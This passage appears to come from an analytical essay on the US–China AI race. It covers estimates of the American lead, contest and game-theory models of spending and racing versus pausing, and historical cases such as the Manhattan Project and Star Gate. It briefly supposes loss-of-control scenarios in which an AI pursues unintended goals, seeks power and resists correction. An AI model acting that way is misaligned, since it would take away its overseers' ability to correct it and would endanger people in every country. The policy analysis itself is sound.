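The harm any of these routes could do depends partly on how long the lead lasts. Estimates of the lead use different measures. Epoch AI compares models on its index. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts how many cyber tasks a model can complete and looks for an earlier model that did as well. CAISI compares American and Chinese models on a suite of standard tests. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation based on scores from a test called LiveBench.

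| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models and the American frontier | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
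| The Business Times | October 2026 | Best Chinese and best American LiveBench scores | 3 per cent, down from 9 in May |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, citing Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months, perhaps widening to 9 |

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Epoch's figure for them is a fair guide to China's position. It may make China look closer to the United States than it is, though, because it leaves out any models that American developers are holding back.

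The size of the gap depends on the skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI and CAISI both tested, was five months behind on cyber tasks and eight months behind overall. AISI's 2025 evaluations had put open models six to ten months behind, so China seems to have gained ground in the field where a short lead matters most. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 on a test of exploiting software flaws.

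The percentage gap between two models' scores is a poor guide to how far one country is behind the other in time. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4, which looks nearly equal. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware reported scores on a different index of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one. Models near the top of a scale can differ greatly in ability but only slightly in score. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) emphasises that the performance gap fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, but the Stanford figure for the following year was 2.7 per cent, and American models stayed ahead throughout.

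Even a figure in months depends on the method. Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot model, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi was eight months behind counting from the American model just below it, and five counting from the one just above. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores. Epoch's four-month gap for open-weight models was also 8 points, which would be nearly seven months if progress runs at 14 points a year. The error range on Kimi's score, from 148 to 159, covers about nine months of progress.

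Most of these readings are consistent with a lead of roughly four to nine months. They don't show a clear trend, and one new model isn't enough evidence that China has caught up or fallen further behind.

### Why followers stay close

China has stayed within months of the United States with a small fraction of the computing power. Each further step in ability requires several times more computing, so a large advantage in chips gives only a modest lead in time. Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months.

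China makes up about half of its lag in AI by following the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. The article compares China to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. American developers run the experiments that fail, while Chinese developers see which methods worked, train on similar material and learn from the finished models.

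Abiri concludes that governments shouldn't give up safety rules for a lead that disappears within months. This is a strong argument against expecting a burst of speed to produce a permanent advantage. But the United States has kept its lead. Chinese models have repeatedly matched what American models could do half a year earlier, but by then the American models had improved.

Coming second is more bearable in one way if a state can easily follow the leader, because it soon gets most of what the leader has. But following alone doesn't let it overtake the leader, and it stops helping if the leader gets too far ahead. If American developers kept their best models for internal research instead of selling access, for example, Chinese developers would have less to learn from just when AI was speeding up research most.

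### Inventing a technology and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a technology with many uses may most benefit the country that spreads it through its economy, even if another country invented it. Using such a technology well takes training and reorganisation. Pruet and colleagues recall that factories first used electricity simply to replace their central source of mechanical power, and suggest that AI users may be at a similar stage.

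If one country's AI makes each worker who uses it 10 per cent more productive, and a fifth of its workers use it, output rises by 2 per cent. A rival whose older model adds only 8 per cent gains twice as much if half its workers use it. In that case, a six-month lead in AI would matter less than schools, managers and electricity supply, which affect how widely AI is used. Beijing's emphasis on using AI across the economy would then be a sensible way to compete while behind in model quality.

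In 2023 work summarised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Allan Dafoe extended this reasoning to war. They thought a country was unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and progress in the robotics that might build them faster has been comparatively slow.

The diffusion argument depends on AI spreading as slowly as earlier technologies did. An AI system that could do a whole job by itself would require less reorganisation, so the country that invented it might gain a lot before rivals adapted. Wide use also takes many chips, because every answer uses computing power. A country short of chips could fall behind in using AI as well as in inventing it.

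### What a decisive advantage would take

In the worst case for the state that comes second, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as the central assumption of the case for racing. They argue that without such an advantage, defeat "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the other states can catch up and together resist the winner.

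There may be no level of AI that beats every weaker level. Very advanced AI could probably dominate a country that had only today's systems, but the leading state's rivals will have advanced too. If ability rises step by step, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would have to turn its advantage into control over its rivals before they caught up. With a six-month lead, it would have to design new weapons, build them in quantity and use them within six months, unless faster research made the lead worth far more. Its rivals could meanwhile steal its model or sabotage its data centres.

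The leader would also have to escape nuclear retaliation. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to make a first strike safe. The strike has to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys and make some choices at random. If the attacker builds an excellent missile shield, the defender can try to smuggle warheads into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon concludes that coming first would not bring a military leap sudden enough to justify panic today.

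Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, citing a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair reason to be less confident, but it can't show that any particular defence would fail. Fearon's argument applies to states with nuclear weapons, such as China and the United States, and mainly to invasion or threats to their most vital interests. These states could still lose markets, allies and influence by coming second, and a country without nuclear weapons has less protection.

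Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make humans more likely to lose control of their own AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This risk lowers A, the value of coming first, along with B. It therefore weakens the argument that states should race because an intelligence explosion might turn a short lead into an enormous one.

### When the prize gap is large

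A government doesn't have to think domination likely for the fear of it to matter. Let q be the chance that the winner gains a decisive advantage, b the value of an ordinary second place and d the value of being dominated. Then

B = (1 − q)b + qd.

With A = 100 and b = 60, as in the earlier example of a comfortable second place, the prize gap is 40 if q is zero. If q is 10 per cent and domination is worth −100, the gap rises to 56. If the government instead rates domination at −1,000, as it might if it expected to lose its independence for good, the gap is 146. Two governments can therefore agree that domination is unlikely and still disagree about whether second place is tolerable.

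A state expects to lose a great deal by coming second if AI greatly speeds up research and the follower lacks the chips to do the same, if the leader can keep its methods and models to itself, and if the leader can turn better AI into power mainly through software. The expected loss is even larger for a state that has no nuclear deterrent or thinks the winner would use its power ruthlessly. It is much smaller if followers keep copying the leader within months, the benefits depend on factories and trained workers, and retaliation remains possible.

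For the United States and China, most measurements to late 2026 fit the smaller gap between coming first and coming second. The American lead is short, heavy spending has not clearly lengthened it, and both countries can retaliate. The main reason to fear a large gap is that AI research could accelerate in the future, which those measurements can't rule out.

Washington also has not settled how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked this of people there who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down. None had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better.

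## Why states fund costly projects that may fail

A government has to decide how much to spend on gaining a lead in AI even if it doesn't know how long a lead it needs, and the money often goes to projects that may fail. A project that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth funding, because its value also depends on how much better it is to win the race than to lose it.

Suppose a project costs 2 and has a one-in-ten chance of working. If it works, it raises the state's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, so on average it adds two points. For a government with a prize gap of 40, those two points are worth 0.8, which is less than the project costs. For a government with a prize gap of 160, they are worth 3.2, so the project is worth funding even though it is no more likely to work.

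### A contest that neither side can afford to leave

The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's best budget depends on the other's. Economists usually study this with a model called the Tullock contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests*, a 2018 paper, traces the model to Gordon Tullock's work of 1967 and 1974 on people who spend money to capture a privilege, such as a monopoly, rather than to produce anything.

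In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one side spends x and the other y, the first side's expected payoff is

B + (A − B) × x / (x + y) − x

where A and B are again the values of first and second place. One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by y / (x + y)². A side should keep adding effort until that increase, multiplied by the prize gap, is worth only the one unit it costs. When the two sides are alike, this happens at

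x = (A − B) / 4

so each side spends a quarter of the prize gap.

Two states might compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, each has an expected net gain of 50 − 25 = 25, even though their combined spending equals half the prize.

Now suppose second place is worth −60. The gap is 160, so each side spends 40. The average of 100 and −60 is 20, so each side expects 20 − 40 = −20. Both would be better off if nobody had thought of the technology, but neither government can do better than −20 by changing only its own budget. If its rival keeps spending 40, a government that stops gets −60 for certain, one that halves its spending expects about −27, and one that raises it to 60 expects −24.

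Both states would do better if they agreed to cut spending. If each spent 20, their odds would still be even and each would expect a payoff of 0. But either could then expect a payoff of 7 by raising its spending to about 37, as long as the other kept to the agreed 20.

How much each side spends also depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula that accounts for this. If the odds depend on the square of each side's effort, a small advantage counts for more, and each side spends half the prize gap instead of a quarter. In the second example, each side then spends 80 and has an expected payoff of −60, the same as it would get by giving up.

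Both versions treat the race as a single contest. In a race with several rounds, a side that falls behind may reduce its effort, as in Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals in such a race spend less than the full value of the prize on average, if someone can win after a finite number of rounds. This limit on average spending gets closer to the full value as the shortest possible race gets longer.

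### Paying for a pilot first

A government can limit its losses on a project that is unlikely to succeed by paying in stages. Suppose an idea has a 10 per cent chance of working, and a pilot that costs 2 shows whether it does. The full project costs 50 and pays 400 if the idea works.

A government in a hurry pays for both at once. It spends 52 and expects 0.1 × 400 = 40, so the plan is worth −12. A patient government pays for the pilot and goes on only if it succeeds:

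−2 + 0.1 × (400 − 50) = 33

The difference is 45 because the patient government avoids paying 50 in the nine cases out of ten where the full project would have failed.

A rival makes patience more expensive. Suppose the pilot takes a year, and let d be the chance that the rival finishes during that year if the idea works at all. Suppose also that a government that commits at once is sure to finish first. Waiting is now worth

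−2 + 0.1 × [(1 − d) × 350 + d × B]

If B is 0, waiting is still better even if the rival is certain to win during the delay, because the government loses only the 2 it spent on the pilot. Committing at once becomes better when d passes 60 per cent if B is −400, or one in three if B is −1,000. In this example, hurrying makes sense only if the government expects coming second to cause it real harm beyond missing the prize.

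Hurrying is much easier to justify when the idea will probably work. With a 90 per cent chance of success, committing at once is worth 308 and waiting for the pilot is worth 313. Even if B is 0, a 2 per cent chance of the rival finishing first is enough to cancel that difference of 5.

### The Manhattan Project as a spending decision

In early 1942, American scientists had four main candidate methods for making the explosive core of an atomic bomb. Three separated uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the ordinary kind, using gas diffusion through a barrier, centrifuges or magnets. The fourth used a nuclear reactor to turn uranium into plutonium. In March, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, told President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible in 1944. Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence", according to the Department of Energy's *More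 Uranium Research*.

Bush then asked for recommendations on all the methods regardless of cost, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Conant, the chemist who had to make them, could back every method for hundreds of millions of dollars, or back one and perhaps end up with no bomb. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* describes how good news about the physics made Conant more afraid. Because several methods now looked likely to work, he reasoned that the Germans would probably get a bomb too, and they might be a year ahead. He wrote that "three months' delay might be fatal."

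Conant also saw that the case for haste depended on what the bomb could do. If the generals thought a dozen or two bombs would only supplement other weapons, he wrote, there would be much less need to bet heavily. He recommended all four methods, partly because physicists whose method was rejected might complain publicly and ruin the secrecy. Roosevelt approved in June after asking whether Bush had the money.

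Backing several methods makes sense when nobody knows which will work, but each extra method adds less to the chance of success. Suppose each of four methods has an independent 40 per cent chance of producing a bomb. Trying two raises the chance that at least one works to 64 per cent, trying three raises it to 78 and trying all four raises it to 87. A government would pay for the fourth only if it valued the extra nine percentage points very highly.

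The project's leaders did respond to results, and in the autumn they dropped the centrifuge, the weakest of the four methods. General Leslie Groves, who had taken charge for the army, then sent a committee of engineers around the laboratories for what the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* calls a final quality check. In December, Bush wrote in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) that he had hoped to narrow the field to one or two methods by then, but that keeping fewer than three did not seem safe.

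Bush gave up staged funding where it would have caused delays. He expected a ten-stage pilot for the diffusion plant by mid-1943 but planned to start on the full 4,600-unit plant without waiting for it. The physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95 per cent or better, so the main doubts were about engineering and time. Bush saw only an extremely small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944 and a good chance by mid-1945. He warned that without top priority for materials and staff, delays might make the project not worth continuing for use in the war. Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

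Bush estimated the total cost at about $400 million but admitted there were too many unknowns for a real estimate. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, separates the cost of building the plants from the cost of running them.

| Route | Plant estimate, December 1942 | Actual plant cost | Plant and operations |
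|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $150 million | $458 million | $512 million |
| Plutonium piles | $100 million | $340 million | $390 million |
| Electromagnetic separation | $10 million, for a small plant | $301 million | $478 million |
| Heavy water, a backup for the piles | $20 million | $16 million | $27 million |
| Thermal diffusion, a late addition | None | $11 million | $16 million |

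The engineers on the review committee had rated gaseous diffusion the most promising method and doubted that the electromagnetic method could make enough material. But the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, after the two diffusion plants had partly enriched it. A government that had funded only gaseous diffusion would probably have waited longer for the bomb.

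The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion up to 1946, about 15 times the first estimate of $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). At its peak, the project took 0.4 per cent of GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for it, while most of Congress knew nothing about the project. The project was still a small part of the war effort. According to Brookings, the United States spent more than three times as much on tanks.

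### The German bomb that was not coming

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on the atomic bomb without the German uranium project and credible reports about it. The German project had started first. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* describes German reactor experiments in 1940 as comparable to those under way in New York. But in January 1941 a German physicist made an error that led his colleagues to rule out graphite, which the Americans later used in their reactors. By the middle of that year, the German researchers had come to think that enriching enough uranium would be hugely expensive and might still fail.

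German leaders considered much the same physics as the Americans but chose not to fund a full-scale bomb programme, partly because they doubted that anyone else could build a bomb in time. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* puts the German programme's budget at 8 million reichsmarks and its staff at fewer than a thousand scientists. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its physicists still had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had done in December 1942.

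American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in 1942, just as Germany was deciding not to make a serious attempt to build one. Vannevar Bush acknowledged that German progress was "substantially unknown" and called comparisons with it "nearly pure speculation". He even welcomed technical obstacles that would delay both sides, because he thought American industry would win a long race.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, was not convinced. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume a full German effort, and that any other assumption would be "unsound and dangerous". In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing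 that Germany had no bomb and lagged far behind in reactor research.

The work went on. By then the government had paid for much of the plant, so finishing a bomb would cost far less than starting one had. The United States was also still fighting Japan. When it became clear that there was no race with Germany, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

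The decision of 1942 was still defensible, because Germany might have managed a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940, and nobody in Washington could rule out that it had. Groves's rule was flawed because failing to find a German bomb project could never fully prove that there wasn't one, so the rule sustained the fear long after the evidence had turned against it.

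### A small stake on a very unlikely result

Fear of a rival can also keep a project going when hardly anyone expects it to work. In 1972 the CIA began paying physicists at the Stanford Research Institute to test remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant or hidden place by mental effort alone. It did so partly because of intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was studying telepathy and similar powers. The Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency later ran the work and employed their own viewers. The programme, called Star Gate by the end, had cost about $20 million by 1995.

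Rumours about American research may have contributed to Soviet interest in telepathy. Around 1960, French magazines reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard the submarine *Nautilus*. The Navy denied it, but the story helped Soviet researchers argue for funding.

Star Gate cost little compared with what success might have been worth. If officials thought that a reliable way to see inside Soviet bases would be worth $10 billion, a one-in-500 chance of success would justify the program's full cost of about $20 million. There was therefore a reasonable case for starting it, but a much weaker one for continuing it for more than twenty years.

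In 1995 the American Institutes for Research reviewed the remote-viewing programme for the CIA. One of its two outside experts, the statistician Jessica Utts, thought the laboratory results were too strong to be due to chance. The other, the psychologist Ray Hyman, did not accept that they showed psychic ability. The reviewers found no case in which remote viewing had guided an intelligence operation, and the CIA ended the programme.

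A pilot project saves money only if a bad result would end it. Nobody had decided in advance which result would end the remote-viewing work, so each ambiguous session could justify another, and the budget was so small that nobody had to decide whether to continue. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, supporters of the centrifuge had to compete with supporters of other methods for scarce engineers and materials, and they lost within months.

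### Who pays for AI

Private investors pay for most of the AI race between states. In January 2026 Meta told shareholders it expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion that year on capital projects, mostly data centres and their equipment. Even the lower figure is more than three times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Stanford University counted $285.9 billion of American private AI investment, which is close to 1 per cent of GDP and more than double the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. The Meta and Stanford figures measure different things and partly overlap, so they can't be added together.

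Chinese firms spend less, but the amounts are still large. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an American think tank's account that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

Public programmes are smaller and harder to compare. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. China's third state chip fund opened in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, and a national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. The Chinese funds will pay out over many years, while the Pentagon's request covers one. These figures omit secret American intelligence budgets and the cheap land, power and loans that Chinese local governments provide.

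Small public budgets don't mean that the governments see little at stake. Suppose customers and investors pay for part of each unit of effort and the state pays only a fraction s. In the two-player contest, each side's total effort then becomes

x = (A − B) / 4s

while the state's own bill, s times x, is still a quarter of the prize gap. In the first example, with a gap of 100, each government spends 25 whether or not it has help. If private money covers nine-tenths of the cost, those 25 units support 250 units of effort. A government can therefore take part in a much larger race without a larger budget.

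This works only while private investors want roughly what the government wants. If investors lost patience, each government would have to decide whether its fear of coming second justified paying the full cost itself. The American government has never had to make that decision for frontier AI.

### When the imagined prize is enormous

Anyone who wants a bigger budget can justify it with these formulas by assuming a bigger prize. Suppose an official sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that coming second will lead to a disaster worth −1,000,000. That adds about 1,000 to the prize gap and 250 to each side's spending. If the chance is really one in a million, each side's spending rises by only 0.25. Experiments and intelligence reports are unlikely to show which probability is right, so the budget depends on a guess.

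The problem can be worse than in the Tullock contest, where rivals spend the same share of the prize however large it is. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) contrasts this with a model in which many contestants compete for several prizes and costs rise with the square of effort. In that model, doubling the prizes doubles everyone's effort and quadruples the total cost. Once the prizes are large enough, the contestants together spend more than all the prizes are worth.

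Diminishing returns limit how much spending a prize can justify. In the contest with a gap of 160, when both sides spend 40, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by about 0.6 of a percentage point and just pays for itself. If that side already spends 80 while the other still spends 40, one more unit adds less than 0.3 of a point and is worth only 0.44. A huge prize can justify a large budget, but it can't make a project useful if it hardly changes the chance of winning. Advocates should therefore have to estimate how much their project would change that chance, which is easier to check than the value of world leadership.

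A government that takes a tiny chance of subjugation seriously must do the same for a tiny chance of a pandemic or a nuclear accident. Efforts to prevent those disasters compete with AI projects for the same funds.

Racing can also cause disaster. Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and they allow the damage from an uncontrolled system to exceed the value of winning safely. When that damage is large enough, pausing serves each state's own interest. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence widens the range of cases in which a pause is rational, because neither side can count on a sprint succeeding. The result depends on an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, which is a guess. Even so, an official who cites enormous stakes as a reason to race must, to be consistent, also take them into account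 when considering a pause.

Governments don't fund every project with a large potential benefit. The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme with American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Congress funded Apollo after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and spending on it reached 0.4 per cent of GDP, as it had for the Manhattan Project. President Carter described the energy crisis as the "moral equivalent of war", yet spending on energy research peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP and fell through the 1980s along with oil prices.

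The lack of a military rival probably explains part of the difference, but goals and customers may also have mattered. The bomb and the moon landing were clear goals with the government as the only customer, while energy research had several conflicting goals and depended on what private buyers wanted. AI involves both a foreign rival and private customers, and neither Washington nor Beijing has named an achievement after which it would stop funding AI.

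## When fear of falling behind makes both sides race

The contests described so far mainly cost the two sides money. A race to build more capable AI may also endanger both of them, because a developer in a hurry can skip some of the slow work of testing a system, studying the results and retraining it. Rendall and colleagues worry most about loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend and resists correction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The damage from such a system would probably cross borders, so a government that speeds up puts its own country at risk as well as its rival's.

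This should make governments more careful, but their response depends on how the extra danger compares with what they could gain by rushing, and on what each government expects the other to do.

### One decision and one shared danger

Abraham and colleagues model this trade-off as a choice that two countries make simultaneously, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, where x is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or a conflict between great powers.

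Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it also brings the danger on itself. Racing pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A − B is again the prize gap. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The expected payoffs for a smaller and a larger danger are then:

| | Each side, if both are cautious | A lone racer | Its cautious rival | Each side, if both race |
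|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 8 | 70 | 74 | 50 | 62 |
| c = 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

With c = 8, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 70 against a cautious rival, and 62 instead of 50 against a racing one. Both therefore race and get 62, although each would have got 70 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint is unreliable here, because each side would want to break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

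With c = 20, racing against a cautious rival brings only 62, so two cautious countries have no reason to change. But if the rival races, racing is still the better choice, because slowing down alone brings 38 instead of 50. Mutual caution and mutual racing are now both stable. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which each government wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

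How confident does it have to be? If t is the chance that the rival will be cautious, caution is the better bet when

t > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

With c = 20, a government needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If c were 13, barely above the threshold, it would need to be 92 per cent sure, and if c were 100, only 12 per cent. Restraint therefore requires less trust when the danger is greater, provided that both sides recognise the danger.

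A larger gap between the prizes for first and second place has the opposite effect. If second place is worth −100 instead of 40, the threshold rises from 12 to 40, and a danger of 20 is no longer enough to restrain either side. A government that talks about dominating its rival may therefore make that rival harder to restrain.

The model looks too pessimistic in predicting that, however large c becomes, neither of two countries already racing would want to stop alone. With c = 1,000, each expects −930 if both keep racing and −942 if it slows down alone. The model applies all of c as soon as one country accelerates, so the second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. In the example, if the second racer added more than 12 to the danger, slowing down alone would be worthwhile.

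### When the choice comes up every year

Governments revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose their pace repeatedly until AGI arrives. Meanwhile, each country benefits from the AI it already has, and how much it benefits may depend on the pace it chooses.

Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year. Let m be the extra income a country gets in a year without AGI by racing alone instead of staying cautious alongside its rival. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual caution is stable as long as

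h × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] + (1 − h) × m < 0

With h at 20 per cent and c = 20, caution can be sustained until racing brings in an extra 2 a year. With h at 5 per cent, an extra 0.42 is enough to make racing the better choice. When AGI looks distant, this year's income matters more than a catastrophe that may be decades away. Abraham and colleagues find that a distant AGI makes caution easier to sustain, but this holds only if caution also brings in more than racing in the meantime. Fast releases have brought AI companies customers and investors, so m is probably positive at present.

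Repetition also lets each side respond to what the other has done. Suppose both countries agree to be cautious, and each will race for good if it catches the other racing. A cheat then gets a single year's head start, which is worth something only if AGI happens to arrive in that year. If income is the same at either pace, the agreement holds when

c > h × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With h at 20 per cent, the threshold drops from 12 to 2.4, so the danger of 8 that earlier produced a prisoner's dilemma is enough to keep both sides cautious.

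The threat works only if cheating is detected in time. In the same example, the agreement holds if each side can detect cheating within four years and fails if detection takes five, because by then there is a 67 per cent chance that AGI has already arrived. It also fails if AGI has more than a two-in-three chance of arriving in the next year, since nobody would have time to retaliate. An agreement made early is therefore easier to keep than one made when AGI is close.

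### A leader that pauses and a follower that does not

The RAND model assumes that both countries are equally strong, while Roussel and colleagues, most of them at KU Leuven in Belgium, allow one to be ahead. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A third, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote two of the other papers against racing discussed here, so the three papers are not independent opinions.

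In their model, a state either races or pauses to make its system safe. A state that pauses loses speed but can still come first. Four quantities determine what it should do:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, combining computing power, research progress and the size of the economy.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
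- The cost of lost control, C, is the damage if the catastrophe happens, measured against a safe win worth 1. An AI built in a race has a 15 per cent chance of causing it.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh the leader's advantage.

Suppose the rival pauses, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. A state should then pause too if

C > W × q × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15 − 1

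A similar formula applies to a state whose rival races. Together, the two formulas produce four possible situations. In the first, both states pause, and in the second, both race. In the third, either outcome can be stable, as in the coordination game. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give these results:

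| Capability gap | Leader's chance when both choose alike | What the states do as C rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both race up to 1.6; either outcome is stable from 1.6 to 8.9; both pause above 8.9 |
| 0.13 | 79% | Both race up to 3.1; both pause above 3.2, with either outcome stable in between |
| 0.2 | 88% | Both race up to 1.4; only the follower races from 1.4 to 3.6; both pause above 3.6 |
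| 0.3 | 95% | Only the follower races up to 3.9; both pause above 3.9 |

Roussel and colleagues say that racing is most tempting when the two states are evenly matched, because that is when it changes the odds most. At exact parity, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. A leader that already has a 95 per cent chance can raise it only to 99 per cent, which isn't worth a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

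A slight lead can be worse for restraint than no lead at all. In the table, mutual racing can persist over the widest range of costs at exact parity, up to 8.9, but a mutual pause is also stable there from 1.6 upwards. With a small gap of 0.13, a pause isn't stable until the cost reaches 3.1. The follower is far enough behind to dislike a pause that would keep it there, and the leader is still close enough to the follower to fear being overtaken.

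American opponents of a pause fear the Subversion outcome, in which the United States slows down and China catches up. This outcome depends heavily on how bad second place is. In the last row of the table, the follower races until losing control is 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If second place were worth half as much as first (W = 0.5), the follower would stop racing at 1.5 times. A leader that wants to pause could therefore make its rival more willing to join by sharing some of the benefits, such as medical research or access to the finished system.

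Nobody can say which row fits the United States and China, because the capability gap isn't measured in months or chips. The thresholds also assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk. At 5 per cent, the cost needed for a pause at exact parity would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain summary of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that whether the conditions for a pause are met today is a separate question.

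### Why doubt can help a pause without cutting off the money

In the KU Leuven model, doubt about superintelligence makes a pause easier, even though a large prize gap can justify projects that will probably fail. This is because doubt reduces what a state gains by cutting corners.

If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent, rather than to 82 per cent. The risk of losing control is still 15 per cent. A mutual pause between equal rivals then becomes stable once losing control is 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, about half the earlier threshold. Once it is more than 2.2 times as bad, mutual racing is no longer stable.

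The same government may still spend heavily during the pause, since its chance of winning depends on its chips and researchers as well as its speed. Doubt weakens the case for skipping safety work much more than it weakens the case for having a programme.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formula one of the two states always wins, and σ only affects which one. A chance that nobody succeeds would lower the value of racing and of pausing equally, so it would not change the choice between them. Pausing becomes more attractive when a government doubts that a sprint would decide the winner. A government could have that doubt even if it thinks superintelligence very likely, for instance because it expects its rival to copy any advance within months.

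### Is the race a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, they argue, a rival would have every reason to attack before the racing state finished its project. The racing state might also fail to control a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. If it did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so winning the race might end democracy in the United States.

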